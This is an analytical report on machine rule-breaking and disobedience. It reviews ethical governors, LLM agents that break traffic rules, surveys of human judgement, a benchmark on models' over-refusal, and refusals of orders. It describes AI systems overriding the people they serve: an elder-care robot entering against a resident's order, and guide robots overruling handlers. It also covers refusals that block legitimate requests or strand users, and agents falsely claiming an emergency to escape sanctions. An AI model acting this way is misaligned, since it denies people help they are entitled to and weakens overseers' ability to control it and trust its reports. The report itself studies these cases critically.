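They also doubt that every agent should have the same ordering, because this would impose the designer's morality on all of them, and some diversity may be useful. But on the road, diversity makes other drivers harder to predict. A car that pulls out and relies on the oncoming car to brake will crash if that car is equally reckless.

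### A governor that consults past cases

An ethical governor is a component that checks an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning is generally credited to Ronald Arkin's group, which designed a governor for autonomous weapons. A later version monitored conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

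A governor that only enforces rules will block justified violations. In *Pro-Social Rule Breaking as a Benchmark of Ethical Intelligence in Socio-Technical Systems*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) propose a governor that sometimes permits such violations. They take the idea of pro-social rule breaking from the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison, who defined it as an intentional violation that promotes the welfare of one or more of the people affected. For example, a lecturer might waive the penalty for late work when a student has had a death in the family.

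Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, built such a governor for a simulated robot that follows an elderly resident around the house and records daily activities. It works in four steps:

1. The robot proposes several actions, such as waiting or following the resident into a room.
2. A rule checker marks the actions that break a programmed rule. One rule bans the robot from any room that the resident has told it not to enter.
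3. Another module scores each action for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery.
4. An evaluator decides whether to contest the rule checker's verdict.

The evaluator has a store of cases, each with an expert opinion on whether an action was acceptable and the intention behind it. It finds the three cases most similar to the current one and takes a vote weighted by similarity. It also has a "character", a set of weights from 1 to 10, one for each value. Ramanayake and Nallur set wellbeing at 9 and the other two values at 3. The governor strongly recommends breaking a rule only if the expert opinion and the character both favour it.

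### The closed bathroom door

In the test, the resident tells the robot not to follow and goes into the bathroom. Visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five. The robot can't see through the wall. It can wait outside, go in or go to its charging station. If it goes in, it disobeys the resident's order and breaks a programmed rule.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared their robot with one that always followed the rules and with a utilitarian one that added up the scores for the three values. The waiting times below are approximate conversions from simulation steps.

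| Situation | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Robot with the new governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| The resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in after over two hours | Goes in after 15 minutes |
| The resident comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in after 15 minutes |
| The resident has had three earlier emergencies | Stays out | Goes in after 35 minutes | Goes in after 5 minutes |

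When the resident never came out, the new governor sent the robot in much sooner than the utilitarian calculation did, and the rule-following robot never went in. When the resident was only slow, the robot intruded for no benefit. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge this and attribute it mainly to the robot's limited view. A robot that checks on people who may have collapsed will sometimes disturb people who haven't, so the designer has to decide how many needless intrusions are acceptable.

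In another test, the robot's battery was low and the stored cases supported going to charge early. The evaluator rejected that option and kept the robot near the resident for longer. The character can therefore prevent a rule violation that the cases support.

The comparison's design favours the new governor. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the robots an incomplete set of rules, arguing that real rules are incomplete too. They also wrote the simulator's scoring functions, so the utilitarian robot's two-hour wait may be weak evidence about utilitarian designs in general. They conclude that their approach better upholds values such as autonomy, but in the bathroom tests their robot was the quickest to override the resident's wishes, as one would expect with wellbeing weighted at 9 and autonomy at 3.

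The tests also left out options that didn't break the rule. A real robot could call to the resident through the door and phone a relative if nobody replied. Either might make going in unnecessary, but the simulated robot could do neither.

### PAVE

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) designed PAVE, an architecture for language-model agents that have to decide when to break rules. They call it the first of its kind, although both earlier designs address the same question. The name stands for perception, assessment, verdict and emulation, the four stages of each decision.

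In the perception stage, the language model lists nearby officers, other agents' behaviour and any hazards, with the distance and severity of each hazard. In the assessment stage, it produces five scores from 1 to 100:

- **Risk** is the chance that someone will catch and punish the agent.
- **Empirical expectation** is the share of nearby agents who are keeping the rule.
- **Normative expectation** is how strongly others think one ought to keep it.
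- **Benefit** is what the agent would gain by breaking it.
- **Legitimacy** is how well the situation justifies breaking it.

The legitimacy of breaking a rule depends on whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is the minimum action needed, and whether a lawful action would have the same outcome. Yehia and colleagues call these criteria necessity, proportionality and absence of alternatives. However, their proportionality criterion covers only how limited the violation is, not how much harm it would do.

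In the verdict stage, the agent must comply if the legitimacy score is below its personal threshold, whatever the other scores are. If the score reaches the threshold, the language model uses the other scores to decide whether to comply. In the emulation stage, the agent acts on the verdict and must not break any rule except the one it has targeted.

The language model sets each agent's threshold once, from a description of its personality. The thresholds ranged from 40 for a fashion designer who trusts her own judgement to 75 for a retired teacher who respects rules. When a fire started near Carlos, a careful scientist with a threshold of 65, his legitimacy score rose from 8 to 91 and he crossed against a red light. Once he was 15 tiles from the fire, the score fell to 42 and he obeyed the rules again.

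Personal thresholds make sense in a simulation of people, who differ in how readily they break rules, but they are harder to defend in a driverless taxi. If the taxi must move because a life is in danger, whether it moves shouldn't depend on a personality that someone wrote for it.

### What the PAVE experiments found

The tests used a simulated town adapted from Smallville, with traffic lights, crossings and one-way streets. In one scenario, eight agents had to escape a café fire, and the quickest way out broke traffic rules. A second added police officers who told agents to hold back. In a third, two agents who were 15 minutes late were about to reach a crossing when they saw others jaywalk.

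The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The baseline is an ordinary Smallville agent that uses the same language model. The middle column shows PAVE without the gate, which is the instruction to comply whenever legitimacy is below the threshold.

| Share of decisions in which agents… | Baseline | PAVE without the gate | PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| broke a relevant traffic rule during the fire | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
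| broke an unrelated rule during the fire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| obeyed an officer | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| jaywalked after seeing others do it | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

The gate mainly stopped agents from copying jaywalkers and from breaking rules unrelated to their escape. It didn't cause them to flee, because they broke traffic rules slightly more often without it. PAVE agents also returned to normal quickly, about 40 simulated seconds after leaving the area of the fire.

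The baseline agents often stayed put because their software rated the fire as unimportant. Smallville agents score the importance of each event, and the scoring prompt uses socially unusual events, such as a break-up, as examples of high scores. The fire got an average of 29 out of 100, while PAVE gave it a severity of 86.5. A fairer comparison would have corrected only that prompt in the baseline. Without this test, it isn't clear how much of the difference during the fire came from PAVE's way of reasoning about rules.

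PAVE's prompts also contain much of what the tests measured. The legitimacy prompt gives a score of 92 to an example with a nearby fire and a red light, and 12 to one with time pressure. It also states that other people's behaviour alone never justifies a violation. The emulation prompt instructs agents fleeing a fire not to take a parked bicycle, and taking other people's property was one of the unrelated violations. The results therefore show that GPT-4o can apply criteria it has just read to cases close to the examples, but not whether it would recognise a good reason that the prompt hadn't described.

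Yehia and colleagues ran each condition only five times. The runs differed slightly in timing, the officers' positions and the order in which agents acted, so close agreement between them is weak evidence of how the agents would behave in new situations. The models, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, all date from 2024. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the others, breaking traffic rules in 62% of decisions during the fire and obeying officers in 71%.

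People wrote all the rules by hand, and no test included a disputed emergency or two authorities who disagreed. In a published example, one score seems to move in the wrong direction. The agent Carlos's empirical expectation rose from 50 to 75 as he watched two jaywalkers, but it should fall when an agent sees people break a rule. Thirty human evaluators rated PAVE's outputs 5.78 out of 7 on average, against 3.42 for the baseline, but they judged whether short excerpts were plausible, not whether each decision was right.

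The gate is also weaker than the term "hard gate" suggests, because Yehia and colleagues implement it as a sentence in a prompt, which a language model can ignore. A line of ordinary code could compare the two numbers and block the violation every time.

### Should an officer's order always prevail?

Yehia and colleagues count it as a success when an agent obeys an officer even though its legitimacy score is high enough for it to proceed. Emma, the fashion designer, reached a junction during the fire with a legitimacy score of 78 and a threshold of 40. She stopped when an officer was four tiles away, before receiving any instruction, and waited while the officer held her back. When the officer let her pass, she crossed against the red light. PAVE recorded the crossing as a violation, though under a real traffic code an officer's signal would normally override the light.

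Emma stopped because the officer's presence raised her risk score from 14 to 73, and it rose to 88 while the officer held her back. The architecture has no separate score for whether the officer has the right to give the order or knows more than the agent does. PAVE therefore bases deference largely on the chance of punishment, which Singh and Singh reject as a test of legitimacy. If Emma had believed that nobody would punish her, the officer's order would have influenced her decision much less.

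There are good reasons to obey an officer at a fire. The officer may know that a fire engine is about to come through the junction, and a crowd can get out more safely if one person coordinates it. In such cases the officer would pass Raz's test for authority, but that depends on what the officer can see. If the fire has spread behind the crowd, and an agent can see the flames but the officer hasn't noticed them, obeying could kill the agent.

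PAVE's tests would count obedience as correct in that case too. Yehia and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which language models, as in Stanley Milgram's studies, gave a stranger increasingly strong shocks because an authority told them to. So designers should not assume that obedience is always right.

Alternatively, the agent could treat the order as strong evidence that the officer had a good reason for it. The agent would then obey unless it had clear evidence that obeying would cause serious harm and that the officer didn't know this. If there was time, it would also tell the officer what it had seen. The agent would sometimes get this wrong, so the designer would need to test how often it overruled an officer who was right.

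### The fire engine in all three designs

Under a traffic code that makes no exceptions, each design could lead the taxi to make way for the fire engine, but for different reasons.

| | Value-based reasoning | Governor with past cases | PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the taxi may mount the kerb | Saving lives ranks above the small risk to pedestrians | Experts approved of similar violations, and the taxi's character agrees | Legitimacy reaches the threshold, and the other scores favour moving |
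| If the pavement is crowded | There may be no single answer | The result depends on whether the stored cases include crowds | The taxi may still mount the kerb |
| If a late passenger is the only reason | It waits if safety ranks above progress | It waits if experts rejected similar shortcuts | It waits, because time pressure scores low |
| What the operator can check afterwards | The arguments and the ordering | The three nearest cases | The scores and a written explanation |

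When the pavement is crowded, value-based reasoning can't determine whether the agent should mount the kerb. The arguments "mount the kerb to save lives" and "stay off it to save lives" appeal to the same value, so each defeats the other, and ranking the values doesn't settle which to follow. The agent would need to compare how many people were in danger and how likely they were to die, but the method doesn't include information about degrees.

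The governor could handle the crowd well if an expert had judged a similar case. If no expert had, it would still look for the three nearest cases, and these might involve taxis taking shortcuts past a queue, in which case the taxi would wait for the wrong reason. Adding cases is easier than rewriting rules, but someone has to notice that a case is missing, and they may notice only after the taxi has blocked a fire engine.

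PAVE has the opposite problem when there is a crowd, because none of its three questions covers harm to pedestrians. Staying in the road would delay the rescue, mounting the kerb is the smallest move that clears the way, and no lawful move would clear it. Mounting the kerb could therefore get a high legitimacy score even with people standing in the taxi's path. A designer could fix this by adding a question about harm to others.

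PAVE might leave the taxi in the road even if the pavement is empty. A high legitimacy score only permits the violation, and the language model then weighs the remaining scores. The benefit score measures what the agent itself would gain, and the taxi would gain almost nothing. If other drivers are staying off the pavement, the empirical expectation also favours compliance. In the experiments, agents broke rules to save themselves from a fire, so the tests didn't cover agents that had to break a rule for someone else. For cases like the fire engine, PAVE would need another instruction for violations that are required, not just permitted.

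## Do people and language models judge rule-breaking alike?

A designer who wants a machine to break rules only when people would approve needs to know which reasons people accept. Many experiments on moral judgement use rare life-and-death dilemmas, such as a runaway trolley heading towards bystanders. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) instead asked people about jumping a queue.

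### Jumping a queue

The researchers wrote 25 short stories about people who wanted to skip a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. Each participant read the stories for one setting and judged whether skipping was acceptable, answering yes or no. Of the 407 people who took part online, 301 passed an attention check.

In each setting, participants were most willing to accept queue-jumping by someone with an urgent reason: a diabetic who needed sugar, someone about to vomit, and a traveller whose flight left in 20 minutes. They were least willing to accept it from someone with no special reason, such as a customer who just wanted a sandwich. They often disagreed about the cases in between.

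Awad and colleagues considered whether people were applying a slightly more complicated rule, that you may skip the queue if you don't want the main service it is for. This would explain why a customer who has dropped his spoon can skip the queue to ask for another. But it would not cover the diabetic, the person about to vomit or the late traveller, who all wanted the main service.

They proposed that people combine three ways of thinking: following rules, comparing outcomes, and asking what everyone could agree to. To measure the last of these, they asked participants about universalisation, meaning how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue. Participants also rated the effects on the people waiting and on the queue-jumper.

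Universalisation correlated most strongly with people's verdicts. Ratings of the harm to people in the queue also mattered, but the queue-jumper's own benefit had no clear effect. That is odd, since the diabetic's need seems to be the whole reason for letting her through. People may have already considered that need when they answered the universalisation question, because a deli that always serves diabetics first is better for anyone who might need sugar urgently.

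The study is weaker evidence that universalisation is the best model of how people think. Awad and colleagues did not compare how well rival models predicted the verdicts, and participants may have chosen their ratings to fit verdicts they had already reached. Asking for the ratings before or after the verdicts made no detectable difference, which does not settle whether they did. People also judged the airport stories differently from the others, but those stories gave different reasons for skipping the queue, so the setting may not be the cause.

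Awad and colleagues turned their findings into a diagram that a machine could use. In the diagram, the facts of a case determine estimates of who gains and loses, and those estimates determine the verdict. An arrow straight from the facts to the verdict represents snap judgements, such as never letting anyone skip an airport queue. They built the diagram from the survey answers, so it would need to be tested on new cases before a designer could rely on it.

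### Vaccines for celebrities

In *Immune Moral Models?*, Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021) asked 156 people about breaking a rule when doing so could lead to deaths. Participants imagined volunteering at a Covid-19 vaccination centre with a limited supply and a public schedule that put high-risk groups first. They could break this schedule by giving some of the doses to local celebrities, who would encourage sceptical people to get vaccinated. This would help protect 300 residents who couldn't have the vaccine because of their immune systems, but the people who lost their doses would wait two more weeks.

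Each participant saw one of three versions, which differed in who would have to wait.

| Average answer | Healthcare workers (high risk) | Over-75s (medium risk) | Ages 50 to 75 (low risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of scheduled people they would make wait | 22% | 35% | 50% |
| Smallest share of people the celebrities must convince | 33% | 43% | 44% |
| Score for willingness to break the rule | 2.10 | 2.47 | 3.02 |

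People were more willing to break the schedule when those who had to wait faced less risk. The differences in the middle row were not statistically significant, so they do not clearly show that people demanded a larger benefit when the risk was higher.

Ramanayake and colleagues argue that neither pure rule-following nor pure utilitarianism explains these answers. A strict rule-follower would give the celebrities no doses, while a utilitarian, they say, would give them every dose in all three versions because 300 people would benefit. They conclude that people break rules to do good only if they can keep the harm to others low.

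The case against utilitarianism is weaker than they suggest. A utilitarian would also count the harm to people who had to wait, and that harm was greater for healthcare workers. The first few celebrities might persuade more people than the last few, so giving celebrities only some of the doses could produce the most good.

The survey's first two questions also required a number from 1 to 100, so participants who would never divert a dose still had to enter at least 1%. It is unclear whether diverting doses broke the rule, because a government official had offered the volunteer the celebrity programme. Some participants may have treated it as an authorised exception.

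### An early comparison with language models

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could predict human verdicts like these. It used 148 stories about three rules: a rule against jumping the queue, a rule against damaging other people's property, and an invented ban on "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. The stories varied in who would gain or lose and whether the act defeated the purpose of the rule.

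| Case | People who said it was acceptable |
|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar skips a deli queue | 88% |
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skips the queue | 5% |
| A man paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
| A man breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| A child cannonballs to escape a bee, though the noise may distract an art class | 70% |
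| A small child cannonballs quietly, but the splash may ruin the art | 32% |

Most models of the time did little better than guessing. When InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made a mistake, it was almost always by sticking to the rule. For example, it upheld a ban on cannonballing, meant to protect an art class, even when there was no class that day.

Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before it gave a verdict. This raised its F1 score from 53.9% to 64.5%, while random guessing scored 49.4%. But accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, and a program that always answered no would have scored 60.8%. These models are now outdated, so the scores don't show how well current models predict human judgement.

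The test also counted the majority's answer as correct, although nearly a third of participants disagreed in both cannonball examples. Jin and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may judge differently. Even perfect agreement with a survey wouldn't make a model's moral judgement right, because a majority can be wrong. Awad and colleagues likewise describe their study as an account of what people think is right, not of what is right.

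### Blind Refusal

More recent models can explain why a rule is unfair, but they won't necessarily help someone get around it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models treat requests to evade a bad rule differently from requests to evade a good one. The paper calls a rule "defeated" if there is good reason not to comply with it.

| Type of case | Example |
|---|---|
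| Illegitimate authority | A city council tries to regulate shipping between states |
| Unjust or absurd content | An employer bans red clothing for no reason |
| Unfair application | The authorities fine one street vendor for having no permit but ignore dozens of others |
| Justified exception | A traveller climbs through a friend's window to get a passport before a flight |
| Control: a sound rule, fairly applied | A fire code limits how many people may enter a building |

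Pattison and colleagues' "justified exception" is a justified violation, as in the taxi example, because the rule is sound and still applies. They combined these types with 19 kinds of authority, including governments, families, landlords, employers and online platforms.

Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote the requests in the voice of ordinary users. Each request had to be for help breaking the rule, rather than writing a complaint or finding a lawyer. Automated filters then removed cases that involved forgery or didn't give enough information to judge the rule. They also removed cases in which a politically moderate person could reasonably defend a supposedly unjust rule. Two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200 finished cases. The final set had 1,081 defeated rules and 209 controls.

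Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, without developer instructions. GPT-5.4 then classified the responses without being told which model had written them. A response counted as help only if it let the user do what they had asked, so responses that offered only sympathy or legal alternatives counted as refusals. Human reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 about which responses helped.

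Overall, the models refused most requests to evade defeated rules, but they helped with these more often (24.6%) than with requests to evade sound rules (4.2%). The table shows how often one model from each family helped.

| Model | Sound rules | Defeated rules | Defeated rules, excluding requests for dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 38.8% | 64.3% |
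| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 33.1% | 50.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 3.8% | 32.3% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5 | 3.3% | 26.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.0% | 14.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 0.0% | 9.7% | 18.8% |
| **All 18 configurations** | **4.2%** | **24.6%** | **40.4%** |

Grok-4 helped most often with defeated rules, but it also helped users evade a third of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rarely helped with either, and its thinking mode made almost no difference. Newer models have replaced many of these, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

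The last column excludes requests that required knowledge someone could use to cause serious harm elsewhere, such as how to defeat a lock or an alarm. These made up more than half of the defeated-rule cases. Caution about dangerous knowledge therefore explains part of the refusal rate, but the models refused about 60% of the remaining requests.

### Did the models see the problem and refuse anyway?

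The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of responses about defeated rules, compared with 4.5% for controls. They did so in 56.5% of the responses that refused a request about a defeated rule. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise that a rule is questionable but still don't help.

The models didn't necessarily agree that the rule was bad in all those cases, because a response counted as discussing the problem even if it sided with the rule, for example by saying that courts usually uphold a homeowners' association's retroactive rules. Human reviewers also found that GPT-5.4 credited responses with such discussion too readily. About 43% of all responses to defeated-rule requests (0.754 × 0.565) both discussed the problem and refused, but for these two reasons the share that recognised the defect and still refused was probably lower.

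Many refusals also included a reason unrelated to respect for the rule. In one case, a doctor wanted to create shadow patient records to avoid reporting patients' immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, partly because duplicate records could cause staff to miss allergies or give the wrong medication. Someone who thought the reporting rule deeply unjust could still agree with that objection.

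Averaged across the 18 configurations, only about 14% of responses to defeated-rule requests refused without examining the rule or mentioning a separate harm. The true figure is probably higher, because GPT-5.4 tended to mark responses as citing separate harms when they had not. Even so, the 75% refusal rate doesn't measure how many responses ignored whether the rule was just.

Some of the cases are also less clear-cut than Pattison and colleagues intended. They excluded forgery because models have good reason to refuse it whatever the rule, but their published examples include requests to upload fake fingerprint data and to send a landlord false reports, which raise a similar problem. Their definitions of justified exceptions include a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work. The filters should have removed such cases because they rejected lateness as an excuse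 for speeding, but the definitions were still part of the instructions for writing the requests.

### Helping a user is different from acting

Pattison and colleagues' results don't show that people and models judge these cases differently, because no comparison group of people answered the same requests. A person might also approve of a doctor evading an unjust reporting rule but not want a chatbot to explain how to hide medical records from an audit.

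One reason is that the chatbot usually can't check the user's story. Suppose a driver says that a fire engine is stuck behind his taxi and asks how to disable the software that keeps the taxi off the pavement. The chatbot has only his word for this, while the taxi's sensors can detect the siren and the fire engine. The driver could also use the same instructions the next day to get round a queue of traffic.

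Universalisation applies to the chatbot too. If it helps one person with a sympathetic story, it will probably help anyone who sends the same message, including people who made the story up. This is a reason for caution with requests for help disabling an alarm, but a much weaker one when the answer would reveal nothing dangerous. Refusing also means not helping users who face rules that really are unjust.

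A model's refusals also don't predict whether it will break rules itself. A model that won't tell a user how to get round an access control might still exceed its own permissions while completing a task, and developers have reported unauthorised actions by their agents. An agent can also break rules readily when its instructions specify which reasons count, as the PAVE agents did during the café fire. Pattison and colleagues gave their models no such guidance, so the refusal rates they measured describe default behaviour and could change if a developer added criteria for judging rules.

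A better test would give people and models the same evidence about a case and ask each whether the rule deserves to be followed, whether they would help someone break it, and whether they would break it themselves. It would also need real requests, including disputed ones, because synthetic cases with obvious injustices leave out the cases people disagree about most.

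## What does an agent owe after breaking a rule or refusing an order?

After the fire engine has passed, the police may have a camera image of the taxi on the pavement. The same image could show a taxi taking a shortcut or protesting against the traffic code. The authorities need to know why the taxi was there to treat these cases differently, so the taxi owes them at least a record of what it did and its reason for doing it.

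### Four types of disobedience

In *Disobedience in normative multi-agent systems*, Slavkovik and colleagues classify intentional rule violations by the agent's reasons and its attitude toward being seen and punished.

| Type | Example | Reason offered | Attitude to being seen | Attitude to punishment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds to arrive sooner | No justification | Hides | Avoids it, or thinks the gain is worth it | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
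| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Justification | Doesn't mind | Expects none | Waiver |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | Explanation | Wants to be seen | Accepts it | Sanction, and a record for reviewing the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | None | Wants to be seen | Wants it | Sanction, and exclusion from the reform process |

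An agent that offers a justification argues that its intentional violation shouldn't be punished, while one that offers an excuse claims it couldn't help breaking the norm. An agent that offers an explanation describes how the act came about without asking for leniency. Protesters offer explanations because they could have obeyed and chose not to. Slavkovik and colleagues also mention an older list of excuses that includes "everyone does it". This hardly fits their definition of an excuse, since a taxi that follows other cars onto the pavement could have stayed on the road.

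Their "justified exception" is what this report calls a justified violation, because the institution records a breach and then waives the penalty. If the traffic code itself had an exception for fire engines, the system would classify the taxi as obedient.

### The taxi's case

Suppose the code has no such exception. The taxi's case goes through four steps:

1. The institution opens a file with the time, the circumstances, the evidence, the taxi's account of what happened and its argument for doing it.
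2. It works out which norms applied and which of them the taxi broke. If information is missing or inconsistent, it reviews the file before going on.
3. It checks the taxi's justification. The argument has to be relevant, fit the taxi's account and not conflict with reliable evidence. The enforcement policy also has to permit a waiver for this kind of breach.
4. It waives the fine but keeps the breach on record. If new evidence changes the classification later, it records that change too.

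The enforcement policy is separate from the traffic code, so the police can waive a fine without weakening the ban.

If the taxi doesn't qualify for a waiver, the institution considers the other types. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, a valid explanation, a demand to change the rule and a willingness to accept punishment. To count as trolling, a violation must lack a reason and also show signs of trolling, such as boasting. Any intentional violation that fits neither description counts as direct disobedience.

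This default can put justified violations in the wrong group. If the evidence confirms that the taxi made way for a fire engine, but the policy has no waiver for that, the institution would fine the taxi and group its case with the shortcuts. For the taxi that heard a siren from a film set, the classification depends on how its software presents the siren. If the software offers it as a justification, the evidence contradicts the claim and the case counts as direct disobedience. If the software offers it as an excuse, the case can count as unintentional, even though the taxi mounted the kerb on purpose.

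Only civil disobedience opens a record for reviewing the rule. But a hundred waivers for making way for fire engines would be better evidence that the code needs an exception than one protest would, so an institution could count its waivers too. It would also need a rule about compensation, because the four responses don't cover it. If the taxi crushed a parked bicycle while making way, waiving the fine wouldn't settle who pays for the bicycle.

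The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the proposal's weaknesses than analysis did, but even a small simulation might have exposed the problem with missing waivers. They also assume that the institution never makes mistakes, and they leave appeals to future work.

### Self-interest presented as necessity

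A taxi caught taking a shortcut can avoid the fine by falsely claiming that a fire engine needed the space. Slavkovik and colleagues expect agents to consider enforcement before they act. In their model, an agent compares its options in pairs, adding up the reasons for and against each. Their example, which uses illustrative points, is an activist deciding whether to post a banned image openly or obey the ban. Posting has 8 points in its favour and 3 against, so it is acceptable. Obeying has 4 in its favour and 5 against, so posting is required. A taxi that gave enough weight to its passenger's hurry could use the same arithmetic to decide to take the shortcut and make the false claim.

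The check in step 3 might not catch it, because a claim passes if no reliable evidence contradicts it. When the only evidence is the taxi's own log, the institution is relying on a record made by the agent under suspicion. It could instead ask for independent evidence, such as the fire service's record of where its engines were.

It could also require the taxi to record its reasons when it makes the decision. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes a driver who runs red lights and drives on the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. Langley wants machines to be able to defend such acts by citing society's norms, but he rejects plausible reasons that the machine makes up afterwards. The agent should store the options it considered and why it chose one, then retrieve that record when someone asks. He concludes that opaque policies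 learned from large training sets are inadequate. His standard would exclude many current systems, including language models whose written reasons may not match what produced the decision.

Investigators can rerun a software agent's decision with different facts, which they can't do with a person's. If they remove the fire engine but keep the late passenger, and the taxi still mounts the kerb, the emergency wasn't its reason. This requires an exact copy of the software and its inputs.

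Patterns across a fleet can also reveal false claims. In the earlier hypothetical example, a fire engine needed the pavement in ten out of 10,000 queues. If one company's taxis claimed this in 100 out of 10,000, at least nine in ten of those claims would be wrong. Whether the cause was a faulty siren detector or something else, the company would have to fix it.

The hardest case is a taxi that deliberately pulls in front of a fire engine to make its claim true, which is the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. Dispatch records would confirm the emergency, so the institution would have to examine what the taxi did beforehand and whether it could have stayed out of the way.

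### Whistleblowing

A whistleblower breaks a duty of secrecy to expose wrongdoing. Slavkovik and colleagues leave whistleblowing out of their four types because it is specific to privacy. It also differs from civil disobedience because a whistleblower may stay anonymous and wants an investigation, not a change to the secrecy rule. *Whistleblowing and the machine* sketches a separate process for whistleblowing, also without experiments.

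Suppose a taxi's software finds that its manufacturer is deleting records of near misses. The reporting process protects the software's report if the taxi had privileged access to the data, makes a serious allegation that reliable evidence doesn't contradict, and uses an authorised channel. The report goes first to the company's compliance office, unless the matter is urgent enough to go straight to an independent auditor or the regulator. The institution replaces the reporter's identity with a pseudonym and logs every investigator who looks up the real identity. It can punish a disclosure that doesn't meet these conditions as a breach of secrecy.

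The written procedure also lets an agent take a report higher if the compliance office fails to act, but the formula for protected reports omits this case. Under the formula, an agent would lose its protection if it took a non-urgent report to the auditor after the compliance office ignored it.

### Refusing an order

An agent that refuses an order may not have broken any norm, but it still owes the person who gave the order a reason. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five tests that an order has to pass before a robot accepts it:

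1. **Knowledge:** does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity:** is it physically able to?
3. **Goal priority and timing:** can it do it right now?
4. **Social role and obligation:** does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. **Normative permissibility:** would doing it violate any normative principle?

An agent can explain a refusal by naming the test that the order failed. In a demonstration, a person told a small robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot refused because there was no support ahead, and when the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked when ordered again.

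The robot had no way to check that promise, so someone who lied could have made it walk off the edge. Its safety principle also covered any possible harm to anyone, however unlikely or minor. Briggs and Scheutz present the system as a proof of concept and say it needs more systematic evaluation. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that the phrasing of a refusal matters too.

Guide dogs learn to refuse dangerous orders. If a blind handler tells a dog to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red, the dog stays put. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that machines working with people should be able to do the same, and sets out five steps that she developed with Peter Stone. A guide robot would:

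1. keep a standing goal, such as the handler's safety;
2. work out what the handler wants now;
3. infer how the handler plans to get it;
4. check whether the plan conflicts with either goal;
5. mediate, by suggesting another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the order.

Unlike the five tests, these steps account for what happens after the next action. If the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, the robot can propose another route at once, so that the handler still arrives. On this account, an agent that refuses an order also owes the user help in finding another way, if there is one.

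Mirsky matches forms of disobedience to six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. A dog that refuses to cross the road is at level 2. A car that breaks a speed limit because its passenger is in a medical crisis is at level 4, and an agent at level 5 would reject its whole mission. The scale doesn't separate refusing orders from breaking laws, although a speeding car is more likely to endanger others than a dog that stays on the kerb. Mirsky also warns that disobedience can erode trust even when it turns out well, and that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey to bypass its safeguards. She wants human designers to keep ultimate control.

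### When a refusal leaves the user stuck

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide-dog case as a game in which a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or blocks them. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal immediately, but among other actions, only the follower can tell the harmful from the harmless. The follower gains 1 point for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for allowing a harmful action or blocking a harmless one.

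Hornig and Mirsky conclude that optimal play reaches the goal if a safe path to it exists. Otherwise the players are in a "safety trap", where the follower keeps the leader from harm forever but the leader never reaches the goal. The scoring makes such a trap attractive to the follower, because it can earn a point for every harmful order it blocks but gets nothing when the leader reaches the goal. The result therefore depends on the leader continuing to push towards the goal. A designer could remove this incentive by giving 0 points for a correct refusal and keeping the penalties.

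The follower in this game never misjudges a danger, and the surroundings never change. A real guide robot might mistake a shadow for a hole and refuse to move, leaving its handler stranded on a safe pavement. The handler would then need a way to overrule it.

### Who may override a refusal?

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, which Slavkovik wrote with a different group of co-authors, proposes a life cycle for orders. The machine checks whether an order is feasible, then whether it is safe, whether it breaks a norm and whether it is efficient. If the machine refuses, it gives its reasons. The user can then try to override the refusal, which makes the machine consider the order again. The reason for the refusal determines whether the override can succeed. Most of the taxi examples below are invented.

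| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | The taxi's battery is flat |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | The passenger wants to get out next to fast traffic |
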